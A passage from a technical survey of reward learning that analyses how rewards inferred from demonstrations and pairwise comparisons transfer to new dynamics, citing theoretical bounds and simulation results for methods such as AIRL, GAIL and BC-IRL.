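Real comparisons are even less helpful because they overlap. The four known rooms allow six pairwise comparisons, but three of them (A with B, A with E and B with E) rule out the same weight directions, because each shows only that w₁ is positive. Together the six leave a quarter of all weight directions possible, whereas six comparisons that each halved the remainder would leave 1.6%.

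The volume removed is also a poor guide to what the learner knows about D. The five comparisons other than E with C together leave 32% of the directions, and D still ranks above A under some of these. The comparison of E with C alone leaves 50%, but D ranks above A under none of them, because D differs from A only by one added spill, as C does from E.

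## Proofs for limited data and for changed environments

The proofs so far apply to a learner that has unlimited data and that learns and uses its reward in the same environment. In practice, data are limited, and designers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulator, for use in another. A second set of proofs covers these cases.

### When the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues prove that even a modest change in the dynamics can make a learned reward worthless. The cause is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while the average stays the same. Let P₁ be the dynamics during training and P₂ the dynamics afterwards, and pick any number L(s, a) for each state and action. By Theorem 4.2, redistribution under P₁ can turn the true reward into a reward r′ with

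$$\sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\, r'(s,a,s') = L(s,a)$$

wherever the two dynamics differ. Demonstrations collected under P₁ cannot distinguish r′ from the true reward, yet under P₂ the average reward of the affected actions can be anything at all.

In the wet-plate example, the true rewards are 20 for the slot and −50 for breakage, and the plate has a 20% chance of breaking, so letting go has an average reward of 6. A learned reward of −10 for the slot and 70 for breakage gives the same average. If the plates then get soapier and half of them break, the average becomes −15 under the true reward and 30 under the learned one. In general, two averages with different weights never conflict, so some pair of rewards gives both the required old average and any new one.

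The theorem allows rewards of any size, which makes the problem look worse than it often is. The learned average shifts by the change in the breakage probability times the gap between the two learned rewards. If rewards are known to lie between −100 and 100, one extra percentage point of breakage can shift the learned average by at most about 1.3.

Theorem 4.2 also requires a reward that depends on the next state, since redistribution is impossible otherwise. The theorem applies to every kind of demonstration in the previous section, but not to comparisons in which the person sees the outcome. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons help determine the reward for transitions that were impossible during training. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment consists mostly of such transitions, the learned reward there depends mainly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

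A reward that depends only on the state and action has a transfer problem of its own. Potential shaping then takes the form of an average over next states,

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

which contains the dynamics P. Suppose Φ is 10 for a dish in the slot and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Under the old dynamics, shaping adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 to the reward for letting go, and the robot pays this back later. With soapy plates the harmless amount would be 4.5, so the learned reward now overrates letting go by 2.7.

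### Demonstrations from two environments

Demonstrations in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. The demonstrations in each environment fit a family of rewards, made up of the true reward plus any shaping for that environment's dynamics. A reward that fits both sets of demonstrations must belong to both families. If all such rewards differ from the true one only by a constant, each of them gives the right behaviour under any dynamics.

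Earlier work proved this for a learner that knows both demonstrators' policies exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that the guarantee can fail as soon as the learner knows the policies only approximately. They assume that demonstrators maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness, a standard model of noisy rationality, and include this bonus when measuring regret.

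Their counterexample has two states, two actions and a true reward of 1 for each step in state 1. In one environment the action has no effect on the agent's next state, so the demonstrator acts at random. In the other the action has almost no effect. Both demonstrators are therefore nearly optimal under the opposite of the true reward, −1 for each step in state 1. The two families of rewards have only constants in common, as the earlier theorem requires. But in a third environment, where the agent has a real choice between staying in one of the states and leaving it, the opposite reward leads to a regret of about 4.8, while no policy can collect more than 10 in discounted reward.

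The trouble is that the families are nearly parallel. If each family is drawn as a line, limited data widen the line into a strip. Two strips that cross at a right angle overlap in a small square, whereas two that cross at a narrow angle overlap over a long stretch, and the learned reward can lie anywhere in the overlap. *Principal angles* extend the idea of an angle between lines to spaces with more dimensions. The smallest principal angle between two environments is always 0, because constants belong to both families, so the next one, α, is the angle that matters. Theorem 3.10 guarantees a regret under any dynamics of at most

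$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\alpha/2)}.$$

Here ε̂ measures how badly the learned reward explains the demonstrations. It is the larger of the two demonstrators' shortfalls from optimal under that reward. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of the randomness bonus. The angle α multiplies the error by 2 at 90° and by about 3,300 at 2°.

The constants can be very large. With the usual randomness bonus, based on Shannon entropy, the bound includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1−γ) and an exponential in the largest reward. With four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a bonus of weight 1, these two factors alone multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and stress that they describe the worst case. A bonus based on Tsallis entropy replaces the exponential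 with a polynomial.

They also examined the role of the angle in a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent off course. Two demonstrators acted in north and east winds of the same strength. They then tested the learned reward in a south wind and in still air with the actions relabelled. Stronger wind made α larger, and the learned reward transferred better, as the theorem predicts. The data sets were large for such a small task, with 1,000 to a million demonstrations.

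With a single demonstrator, Theorem 3.11 guarantees transfer only to similar dynamics. Part of its error bound grows with the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and more demonstrations do not reduce that part.

All of this assumes that the reward does not depend on the next state. If it does, a second environment still helps but may not be enough. Leaving shaping aside, an average reward of 6 at a 20% breakage rate and −15 at a 50% rate imply rewards of exactly 20 and −50. If a plate could also chip, there would be three unknown rewards and only two equations, so the learner would need a third environment.

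### Choosing which environment to ask for

Collecting demonstrations often takes much more effort than changing a simulator's friction or moving a few walls. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration from a fixed list. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, r = w·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is the feature vector of a state and action. They also assume that the learner knows how random the demonstrator's behavior is (the "temperature").

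A demonstration reveals something about a change in the weights only if that change would alter the demonstrator's behaviour. For each environment P, a matrix H_P records how strongly the best policy reacts to a change in each direction. The directions with any reaction form the *identifiable subspace*. Shaping lies outside it, as do changes to the reward of unreachable states. Adding up the matrices of all the demonstrations so far gives the information collected, H. The *information gain* of an environment is the largest ratio between what it would add and what the learner already has:

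$$g(P) = \max_{v} \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H\, v},$$

where v ranges over the directions that at least one listed environment can reveal. The gain is high if behaviour in P depends on some aspect of the reward that the data have hardly touched. For the same reason, the current reward is likely to fail in P. Villin and colleagues prove that the regret in P is at most g(P) times a factor that is the same for all environments, so asking for a demonstration where the gain is highest also attacks the worst guarantee.

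The matrices depend on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, so it begins by going through all the environments in turn. After this warm-up it uses its own estimate of the reward to compute the gains. With n rounds of m demonstrations each, the regret in every listed environment is then at most of the order

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the listed environments reveal between them, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects how much the demonstrator's trajectories vary. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner simply kept going through the list, the guarantee would contain the number of environments in place of d_U, which is worse for a long list of similar ones.

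For an environment not on the list, the bound has an extra term for directions that no listed environment reveals. Only a better list can shrink this term, no matter how many demonstrations are added.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. This learner skipped the warm-up, so the theorems do not cover it. The version with the warm-up, which took a third of the budget, caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The warm-up length that the proofs require depends on unknown quantities, and in these experiments it was evidently longer than necessary.

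The learner often chose mazes with no reachable goal. The simulated demonstrator wandered at random there, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good. A person in such a maze might stand still or search systematically, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion. Villin and colleagues analyse a demonstrator who does not fit the model, for example because the learner has assumed the wrong temperature. In that case, they add an error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the assumed optimum.

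In a further experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations from ten randomly generated environments that differed to varying degrees, then measured the worst regret over 1,000 new environments. It was 0.13 for a learner that chose its environments from the start and 0.20 for one that cycled through them. With a single environment, it was 0.24 for IRL and 0.20 for behavioural cloning. A reward learned in one environment thus transferred slightly worse than copied actions, contrary to the usual argument for learning rewards.

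### What a limited number of comparisons determines

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the main results on limited comparisons. Its basic setting is a single choice, such as a language model's response a to a prompt s, with a linear reward r = w·φ(s, a) and known features φ. A person compares n pairs, with answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner fits weights ŵ by minimising the comparison loss.

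Let xᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in pair i. The data then have the information matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top,$$

and with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the weights satisfies

$$\sqrt{(\hat w - w)^\top (M + \lambda I)(\hat w - w)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

On the right side, d is the number of features, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, C is a constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. If λ is close to zero, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs that the person compared, and doesn't include errors on other pairs. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

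The number κ reflects how informative each answer is. It is the variance of the answer when the two options differ as much as the assumptions allow. If that maximum difference is close to 0, κ is about ¼ and 1/κ² is about 16. If it is 5, the person almost always gives the same answer, and 1/κ² rises to about 23,000.

To turn this into a guarantee about behaviour, Zhu and colleagues use a *pessimistic* learner. It keeps every weight vector that the bound allows, scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives, and picks the policy with the highest such score. Its regret is at most the right-hand side of the bound above, up to a constant, multiplied by

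$$\left\lVert (M+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,(\bar\varphi^* - v) \right\rVert.$$

In this coverage term, φ̄* is the average feature vector of the best policy, and v is a reference vector that the designer chooses, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The term is large if the best policy differs from the reference in a direction in which the compared pairs rarely differ.

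In the five-room example, suppose that 90 of 100 comparisons are between A (goal, no spill) and E (neither), and 10 are between E and C (spill, no goal), with E as the reference. The coverage term is √(100/90), or 1.05, for a policy that chooses A. For room D, which has both a goal and a spill and appears in no comparison, it is √(100/90 + 100/10), or 3.3. The learner can therefore estimate D's reward, but with about three times the uncertainty it has for A. If no comparison involved a spill, the term for D would grow without limit as λ goes to zero, while the term for A would stay at 1.

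The guarantee requires good coverage only of the best policy. A pessimistic robot with no data on spills stays in A when someone unlocks D because the lowest score D could have is very low, not because it has learned that D is bad. If spills were desirable, D would be the best room, the coverage term would be huge, and the robot would miss the higher reward in D by staying in A. Pessimism makes the robot avoid unfamiliar states whose rewards are uncertain, but it does not make the robot's reward estimates more accurate.

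### How a small reward error becomes a large regret

The usual practice is to fit one reward and pick the policy that scores highest. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. The dish robot can illustrate their example, which has four actions. The true weights are −1 for dropping the dish and 0.1 for lining it up with the slot first.

| Action | Features (drop, line up) | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
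|---|---|---|---|
| Line up, then drop | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| Drop | (1, 0) | −1 | n |
| Lower | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Line up, then lower | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the two ways of dropping the dish. The other is between dropping it and lowering it, and the person has about a 27% chance of getting that one wrong, as the Bradley-Terry model implies for a reward difference of 1. If they do, the fitted weight on dropping is as high as the limit on the weights allows, about 1.4, and the robot drops the dish, with a regret of at least 1. Adding more comparisons between the two ways of dropping never corrects this.

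This is the simplest form of reward misidentification, and the average error barely reflects it. The weight of dropping is off by about 2.4, but with 1,000 comparisons this adds only about 0.07 to the root-mean-square error, because it affects a single pair. Held-out accuracy would hardly change either, since a test set from the same source would contain the misjudged pair about once in a thousand comparisons.

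A short calculation shows where the regret comes from. Let J be the true return of a policy, Ĵ its return under the learned reward, π* the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest learned return. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*),

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \bigl[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is how much the learned reward underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. Training makes the error small on average over the training pairs, but the robot picked its policy for a high score, and that policy's actions may be rare in the data. If Ĵ is a pessimistic score, the second bracket is zero or negative with high probability. This leaves only the first bracket, so the coverage term involves only the best policy.

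In the example, the pessimistic robot treats the weight of dropping as unknown and rules out both kinds of drop. It is much surer about the weight of lining up, because nearly every comparison varies that feature. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard 95% interval for this weight is roughly 0.06 to 0.14, so the robot lines the dish up and lowers it. This is the best action, although it appears in no comparison. The robot avoids the actions that the person saw most often. How often an action was seen is therefore a poor guide to whether its reward is reliable, and the feature differences in the data are a better one.

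Zhu and colleagues simulated this case with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The error in the fitted reward shrank as their bound predicts, but the policy that scored highest under that reward did not improve. The pessimistic policy's regret approached zero. They also prove that no method can do better than pessimism by more than a constant factor over all problems with the same coverage.

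Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm is hard to apply directly to a neural network. Developers of language models usually add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the original one. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for this penalty, because it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data. The dish example suggests that the penalty is an imperfect substitute, because it measures distance from old behaviour rather than uncertainty about the reward, which is the source of the risk. If the original policy produced the clips, it drops almost every dish, and a policy that stays close to it will keep dropping them.

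The bound also depends on the reward being linear. For a nonlinear reward with bounded curvature, the corresponding bound includes an error that remains however large n becomes. Zhu and colleagues left open how to remove it.

### Comparing whole trajectories

The same bound holds for comparisons of whole trajectories, with the features summed along each trajectory. The constant is larger because long trajectories can differ more in return. If the return can differ by up to 1 per step, going from one step to ten raises 1/κ² from 26 to about 490 million in the worst case. The pessimistic learner also needs the dynamics, in order to compute which states each policy would visit.

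*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach beyond linear rewards, including to rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. Its algorithm also keeps a set of plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them. It can match any target policy that the data cover, with a number of comparisons that grows only polynomially. The paper's lower bounds show that some coverage of this kind is necessary.

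The coverage requirement is demanding because it applies to whole trajectories. Suppose a task has ten steps with four actions each, the actions don't affect which state comes next, and the data come from random behaviour. The best action at each step makes up a quarter of the data for that step, but the best sequence of ten actions appears in only about one trajectory in a million. A learner that sees the reward of every step needs data that cover only the individual steps. According to *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learning from a fixed set of comparisons is strictly harder because the data must cover whole trajectories.

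That requirement depends on the kind of feedback. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a 2025 result for learners that receive an outcome signal for each trajectory instead of a reward for each step. Regression can split these outcomes into estimated rewards for each step, and coverage of states and actions is then enough. But if a trajectory's score is a more complicated function of what happens in it, learning from outcomes may require an impractical amount of data.

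### Both kinds of data in one framework

Zhu and colleagues also apply their analysis to maximum-entropy IRL and get a bound of the same form as the one for comparisons. The matrix in the comparison bound includes only the feature differences between trajectories that someone was asked to compare. Because a demonstration is a choice from all possible trajectories, the matrix in the IRL bound averages over the feature differences between all pairs of trajectories, including those that no demonstrator produced.

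This breadth comes with a weak guarantee for demonstrations, because the error bound contains the number of possible trajectories as a factor. With four actions and ten steps, there are about a million trajectories, so the bound requires 10¹² times as many demonstrations. The bound may well be loose, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that treating each demonstration as many pairwise comparisons could improve it. But κ is also a real obstacle. In the five rooms, the true rewards of A and C differ by 110, so κ is at most about e⁻¹¹⁰, and the bound is useless for any feasible number of demonstrations.

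Villin and colleagues' matrix H plays the same role for demonstrations as M does for comparisons. In both cases, the error is small only in the directions the matrix covers, and the regret depends on how much the new policy relies on other directions. The error in the weights falls as 1/√n in both, but the regret falls as 1/n for Villin and colleagues and as 1/√n for Zhu and colleagues. This difference comes from the kind of policy and does not mean that demonstrations are more informative. Villin and colleagues compare policies that keep some randomness, so a small error in the reward changes behaviour only slightly and the regret is proportional to the square of the error. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action can switch abruptly from one action to another, so its regret can be proportional to the error itself.

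Both theories also suggest which data to collect next. With demonstrations, the next environment is the one with the highest information gain. With comparisons, Zhu and colleagues recommend the pair whose feature difference the earlier pairs cover least. In the five rooms, after many comparisons of A with E, that would be a pair such as E and C, which differ in whether there is a spill. If the designer has left out a feature, such as the combination of a goal and a spill, neither method helps, and the matrices can look complete while room D's score is still wrong.

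## Simulation tests of rewards learned from demonstrations

The proofs so far cover small environments or rewards with known features. Simulated robot tasks usually meet neither condition, so researchers train a neural network to compute a reward from joint angles and velocities, and then test that reward. In a simulator, they can write a true reward, train an expert on it and hide it from the learner. They can then run the retraining test, often with a new start, goal or dynamics. Most of these experiments involve a family of methods called adversarial imitation.

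### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy network and a *discriminator* network against each other. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), the probability that they came from the expert rather than the policy. In each training cycle, the policy acts in the environment, the discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier on the policy's data and the expert's, and the policy then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward −log(1 − D). An action with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3, and one with D = 0.1 gets only 0.1, so the policy shifts towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

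As the policy improves, its data become harder to distinguish from the expert's. Once the policy behaves exactly like the expert, every state and action is equally likely to have come from either, so the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. The reward is then 0.69 for every action in every state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, as Ng and Russell's all-zero reward does.

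In practice, the final discriminator can be misleading as a reward function. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. Separately, they trained a policy on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, from clumsy to skilled. They then scored all of these data with each saved discriminator. The early discriminators recognised the clumsy behaviour well, but the late ones gave it a higher reward than the skilled behaviour.

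Luo and colleagues attribute this failure to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities while they learn new ones. By the end of training, the discriminator has spent many iterations separating a near-expert policy from the expert, and no longer classifies clumsy behaviour correctly. A policy trained from scratch is clumsy at first, so the rewards it receives early on are the least reliable. The imitation results do not show this failure. On the four-legged Ant, the GAIL policy had a return of 2,968, slightly above the expert's 2,958.

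### How AIRL keeps a reward

Fu and colleagues addressed the first of these problems with AIRL, the adversarial IRL method that failed Gleave and colleagues' retraining test in PointMaze. AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the program simply computes. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which works out to f − log π. When the policy has matched the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but now this requires exp f = π, and hence f = log π. If the expert lowers the dish 90% of the time and lets go 10% of the time, f is −0.1 for lowering and −2.3 for letting go. The discriminator has become uninformative while f still ranks the actions.

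However, f is a poor reward to use in other environments. For a noisily rational expert, log π(a | s) equals the *advantage* of the action, which is its expected return minus the value of the state. The advantage depends on the dynamics of the training environment. An agent that maximises it copies the expert's choices, even if a wall has moved and one of those choices now causes a collision.

AIRL therefore splits f into two parts,

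$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term with h has the form of potential shaping. Since g depends only on the current state, it usually cannot represent shaping. Training can thus put the shaping into h and leave the reward in g, and the designer keeps g and discards h. Theorem C.1 shows that this works if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, f reaches its optimum, and all states are *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value of each state plus a constant.

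A chessboard shows why the states must be linked. If a robot has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, each square leads only to squares of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and −1 to the reward of every white square doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the additions cancel as it alternates. This shaping depends only on the current state, so g can absorb it. If the robot can later stand still, it earns an extra 0.9 per step by waiting on a black square, which adds up to a discounted total of 9 if it waits for ever. Letting the robot stand still during training would have linked the colours and removed the problem.

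Fu and colleagues also state a theorem for random dynamics, but its proof has a gap. It requires all possible next states to have the same potential, but only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for every action. For example, if the next state is random and no action affects it, all states can be linked, but the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward. The added constant can also cause problems. In Knox and colleagues' grid world, where the agent could prolong an episode, a constant was enough to keep the agent from the goal.

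A converse theorem explains why the learned reward is restricted to states. If the true reward depends only on the state, then any learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. The proof uses three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Leaving A earns 1, leaving B earns −1, and both lead back to S. A learner could assign the 1 to choosing a and the −1 to choosing b, which gives the same behaviour. But if the effects of the two actions are swapped, the agent still chooses a, lands in B and earns a true reward of −1 on every round.

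### A moved wall and a damaged body

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a new policy trained on it under changed dynamics was optimal. When the reward also depended on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the new policy did only marginally better than random behaviour. The gap in the proof mattered little here because four actions in each of 16 states give 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials.

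They then trained rewards in a maze where a point had to get past a wall through an opening on the left, and moved the opening to the right for the test. New policies consistently reached the goal only when trained on a state-only reward learned by AIRL. Rewards that also depended on actions favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. A GAIL policy copied to the new maze scored −29.9. An older adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories scored about −41, but it also did badly in the original maze, so its score is not evidence about transfer.

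The other test changed the agent's body. The expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs.

| What was transferred to the damaged ant | Mean true return over five runs |
|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| Trajectory-based method, new policy | about −44 |
| GAIL policy, copied | −58.8 |

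The original ant ran sideways, but the policy trained on AIRL's reward turned the body to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs. No demonstration contained this gait, so the reward had captured something about progress and not just the expert's movements. However, the policy achieved only 41% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

A policy copied into a damaged body does not always fail, so copied policies are an important baseline. In *oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL to policies with several sub-policies, a copied AIRL policy scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, compared with 335.4 for a policy trained on that ant with the true reward. On an ant with legs twice as long, the scores were −11.6 and 142.9, respectively. None of these scores measures the learned reward, because no policy was trained on it in the new body.

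AIRL has had mixed results in later retraining tests, and details of the original set-up may explain part of the difference. To keep the reward from losing its ability to guide early policies, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on policy data from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. They also used a reward term g that was linear in its inputs, so it could not fit narrow peaks around the demonstrations, and it extended any trend in the data to states outside the data. Luo and colleagues, whose version of AIRL did much worse, used three hidden layers for g.

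### Rewards that peak on the demonstrations

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, trace poor generalisation to the maximum-entropy loss itself, which favours the demonstrated trajectories over all others. If the reward is a flexible network, training can keep reducing the loss by assigning high reward to a narrow band of states along the demonstrations and uniformly low reward to the states around it. This reward separates the expert's data from other data very well, but it gives a policy that starts outside the band no indication of which way to go.

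BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces. In the inner step of each round, the policy acts in the environment, the current reward scores the states it visits, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO updates the policy. In the outer step, the program compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states, using the squared difference, the usual loss for behavioural cloning. It then adjusts the reward, rather than the policy, to reduce this loss. This requires differentiating through the policy update, which means calculating how a small change in the reward would have changed the updated policy.

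A one-dimensional case shows the calculation. A robot's hand starts at position 0, and the policy moves it by θ on average, with some random variation. The expert moves it by 1. Let the reward for landing at x be −(x − ψ)², so that ψ is the position of the peak. A simple policy-gradient step with learning rate α gives

$$\theta' = \theta + 2\alpha(\psi - \theta), \qquad L = (\theta' - 1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi} = 4\alpha\,(\theta' - 1).$$

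If θ and ψ are both 0 and α is 0.1, the gradient is −0.4, so the peak moves to the right and the next policy update follows it. The process settles when θ and ψ both reach 1. This toy reward is bowl-shaped by design, but a neural network has to learn that shape. Exploration pushes it to do so, because the policy visits states that the expert never visited and the reward there affects the next update. A reward that is flat away from the demonstrations therefore gives a policy that matches the expert badly.

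Szot and colleagues update the policy once per round and carry it over to the next. Their method needs an algorithm whose update uses the reward directly, which rules out some popular ones. It is also sensitive to tuning. With reward and policy learning rates of 0.001, every run succeeded in the training setting of a reaching task, but success fell to 28% when the policy learning rate was ten times higher.

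### Weak guidance or a wrong goal

In the simplest test, a point moved on a plane for five steps. Four demonstrations ran from the corners to a goal in the centre. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the four paths and low elsewhere, while BC-IRL learned one that rose towards the centre from all sides. For the retraining test, Szot and colleagues trained new policies for 5 million steps from starting areas that did not overlap with the old ones. The figures are final squared distances to the goal, averaged over three runs.

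| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy, computed exactly | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

f-IRL is a maximum-entropy method that matches how often the expert visits each state. Guided cost learning shows an extreme form of the PointMaze pattern. Its own policy reached the goal exactly, but a new policy trained on the same reward from the same starts ended far away. The exact method has access to the whole state space and doesn't need to estimate the normalising sum from samples, so its errors suggest a fault in the loss rather than in the sampling. The comparison between BC-IRL and AIRL is less certain than the averages imply, because AIRL's average of 0.53 has a spread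 of 0.78, which suggests that some runs reached the goal and others did not.

In the same paper, when Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for 15 million steps, three times as long, AIRL's reward brought it to within 0.08 of the goal. All four arms of the X meet in the centre, so AIRL's reward peaked close to the goal, 0.04 away compared with 0.02 for BC-IRL. A perfect planner would therefore have done well with either reward, and much of AIRL's failure came from weak guidance rather than a misplaced peak.

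This distinction affects how to interpret a retraining test. The regret bounds of the previous sections assume a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and by that standard AIRL's reward was nearly correct, but it was much worse with a fixed training budget. AIRL also discards the shaping term h, which would normally provide guidance towards a distant goal. Shaping speeds up learning in the environment it came from but may mislead in another. BC-IRL's bowl-shaped reward helps when the start states change, but Szot and colleagues did not test whether it still helps when the dynamics change after training.

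With an obstacle in the point's way during both training and testing, BC-IRL's lead over the exact maximum-entropy method nearly disappeared. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended 0.79 from the goal on average, compared with 0.83 for the exact maximum-entropy method and 1.42 for AIRL. Even from the starting positions used in training, new policies ended 0.62 from the goal, although the policy trained alongside the reward had ended 0.08 from it. A hand-written reward for each reduction in the distance to the goal worked better than the learned one.

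The main experiment used a simulated Fetch robot, whose seven-jointed arm had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal in 20 steps. All 100 demonstrations had goals inside a 20-centimetre cube. The tests used larger cubes, with sides of 25, 40 and 55 centimetres. The training cube made up only 5% of the volume of the largest, which was the hardest test.

| What was transferred | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
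|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| AIRL policy, copied | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL policy, copied | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning, copied | 86% | 56% | 35% |

At 40 centimetres, policies trained on either learned reward did far better than any copied policy, as the usual argument for learning rewards predicts. But they also had the advantage of practice in the new setting, which the copied policies did not get. At 55 centimetres, policies trained on AIRL's reward did no better than copied ones. (Another table in the paper gives AIRL 38% on the same test, which does not change this conclusion.) Results were similar when the tests excluded the training region, with 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL.

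More demonstrations from the small cube hardly helped. In the hardest test, AIRL's reward led to 42% success with five demonstrations and 38% with 100, while BC-IRL's led to 69% and 76%. The training policies were nearly perfect throughout. Where the demonstrations were and how the methods extrapolated from them apparently limited the rewards more than the number of demonstrations did.

The result of the retraining test can depend heavily on the policy's starting point, and a reward that trains new policies well may still make a working policy much worse. In the 25-centimetre test without the training region, AIRL's copied policy succeeded 74% of the time, and new policies trained from scratch on AIRL's reward succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. When Szot and colleagues continued to train the copied policy on that reward, its success rate fell to 5%.

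Szot and colleagues also tested a robot hand with three fingers and nine joints, using a single demonstration. With the widest variation in starting positions, the final squared distance was 0.006 for BC-IRL and 0.012 for AIRL. But AIRL was already less accurate in the training setting (0.007, against 0.002 for BC-IRL), so this is weaker evidence of a difference in generalisation.

### Rewards that read actions

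A state-only reward cannot penalize a movement for wasting energy or straining a motor. This restriction may lower performance even when the environment stays the same. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests on HalfCheetah, AIRL's policy scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that also depended on the action, close to the expert's 1,811.

Luo and colleagues wanted to keep actions in the reward without the shaping that comes with them. A function of the state and action can add the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) only if it in effect predicts the next state s′. Their method, DARL, tries to prevent this prediction. One network compresses the state, another compresses the action, and the discriminator receives only the resulting codes. DARL trains a further network to predict the next state from these codes. It trains the compressing networks to help the discriminator while keeping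 the *mutual information* between the codes and the next state low, so that the codes contain as little information as possible about the next state.

DARL saves its discriminator every five iterations to counter forgetting. The final reward is the average over all the saved versions, about 100 after a full run of 500 iterations. The early versions help guide unskilled policies, and the later ones help guide skilled policies.

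Luo and colleagues gave each method eight expert trajectories on four simulated bodies, then trained new policies while gravity varied from trajectory to trajectory. Besides returns, they measured *reward consistency*, the share of policy updates for which the policy's returns under the learned and true rewards change in the same direction, which would be about half by chance.

| Body | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL with actions | GAIL | GAIL with all past data |
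|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
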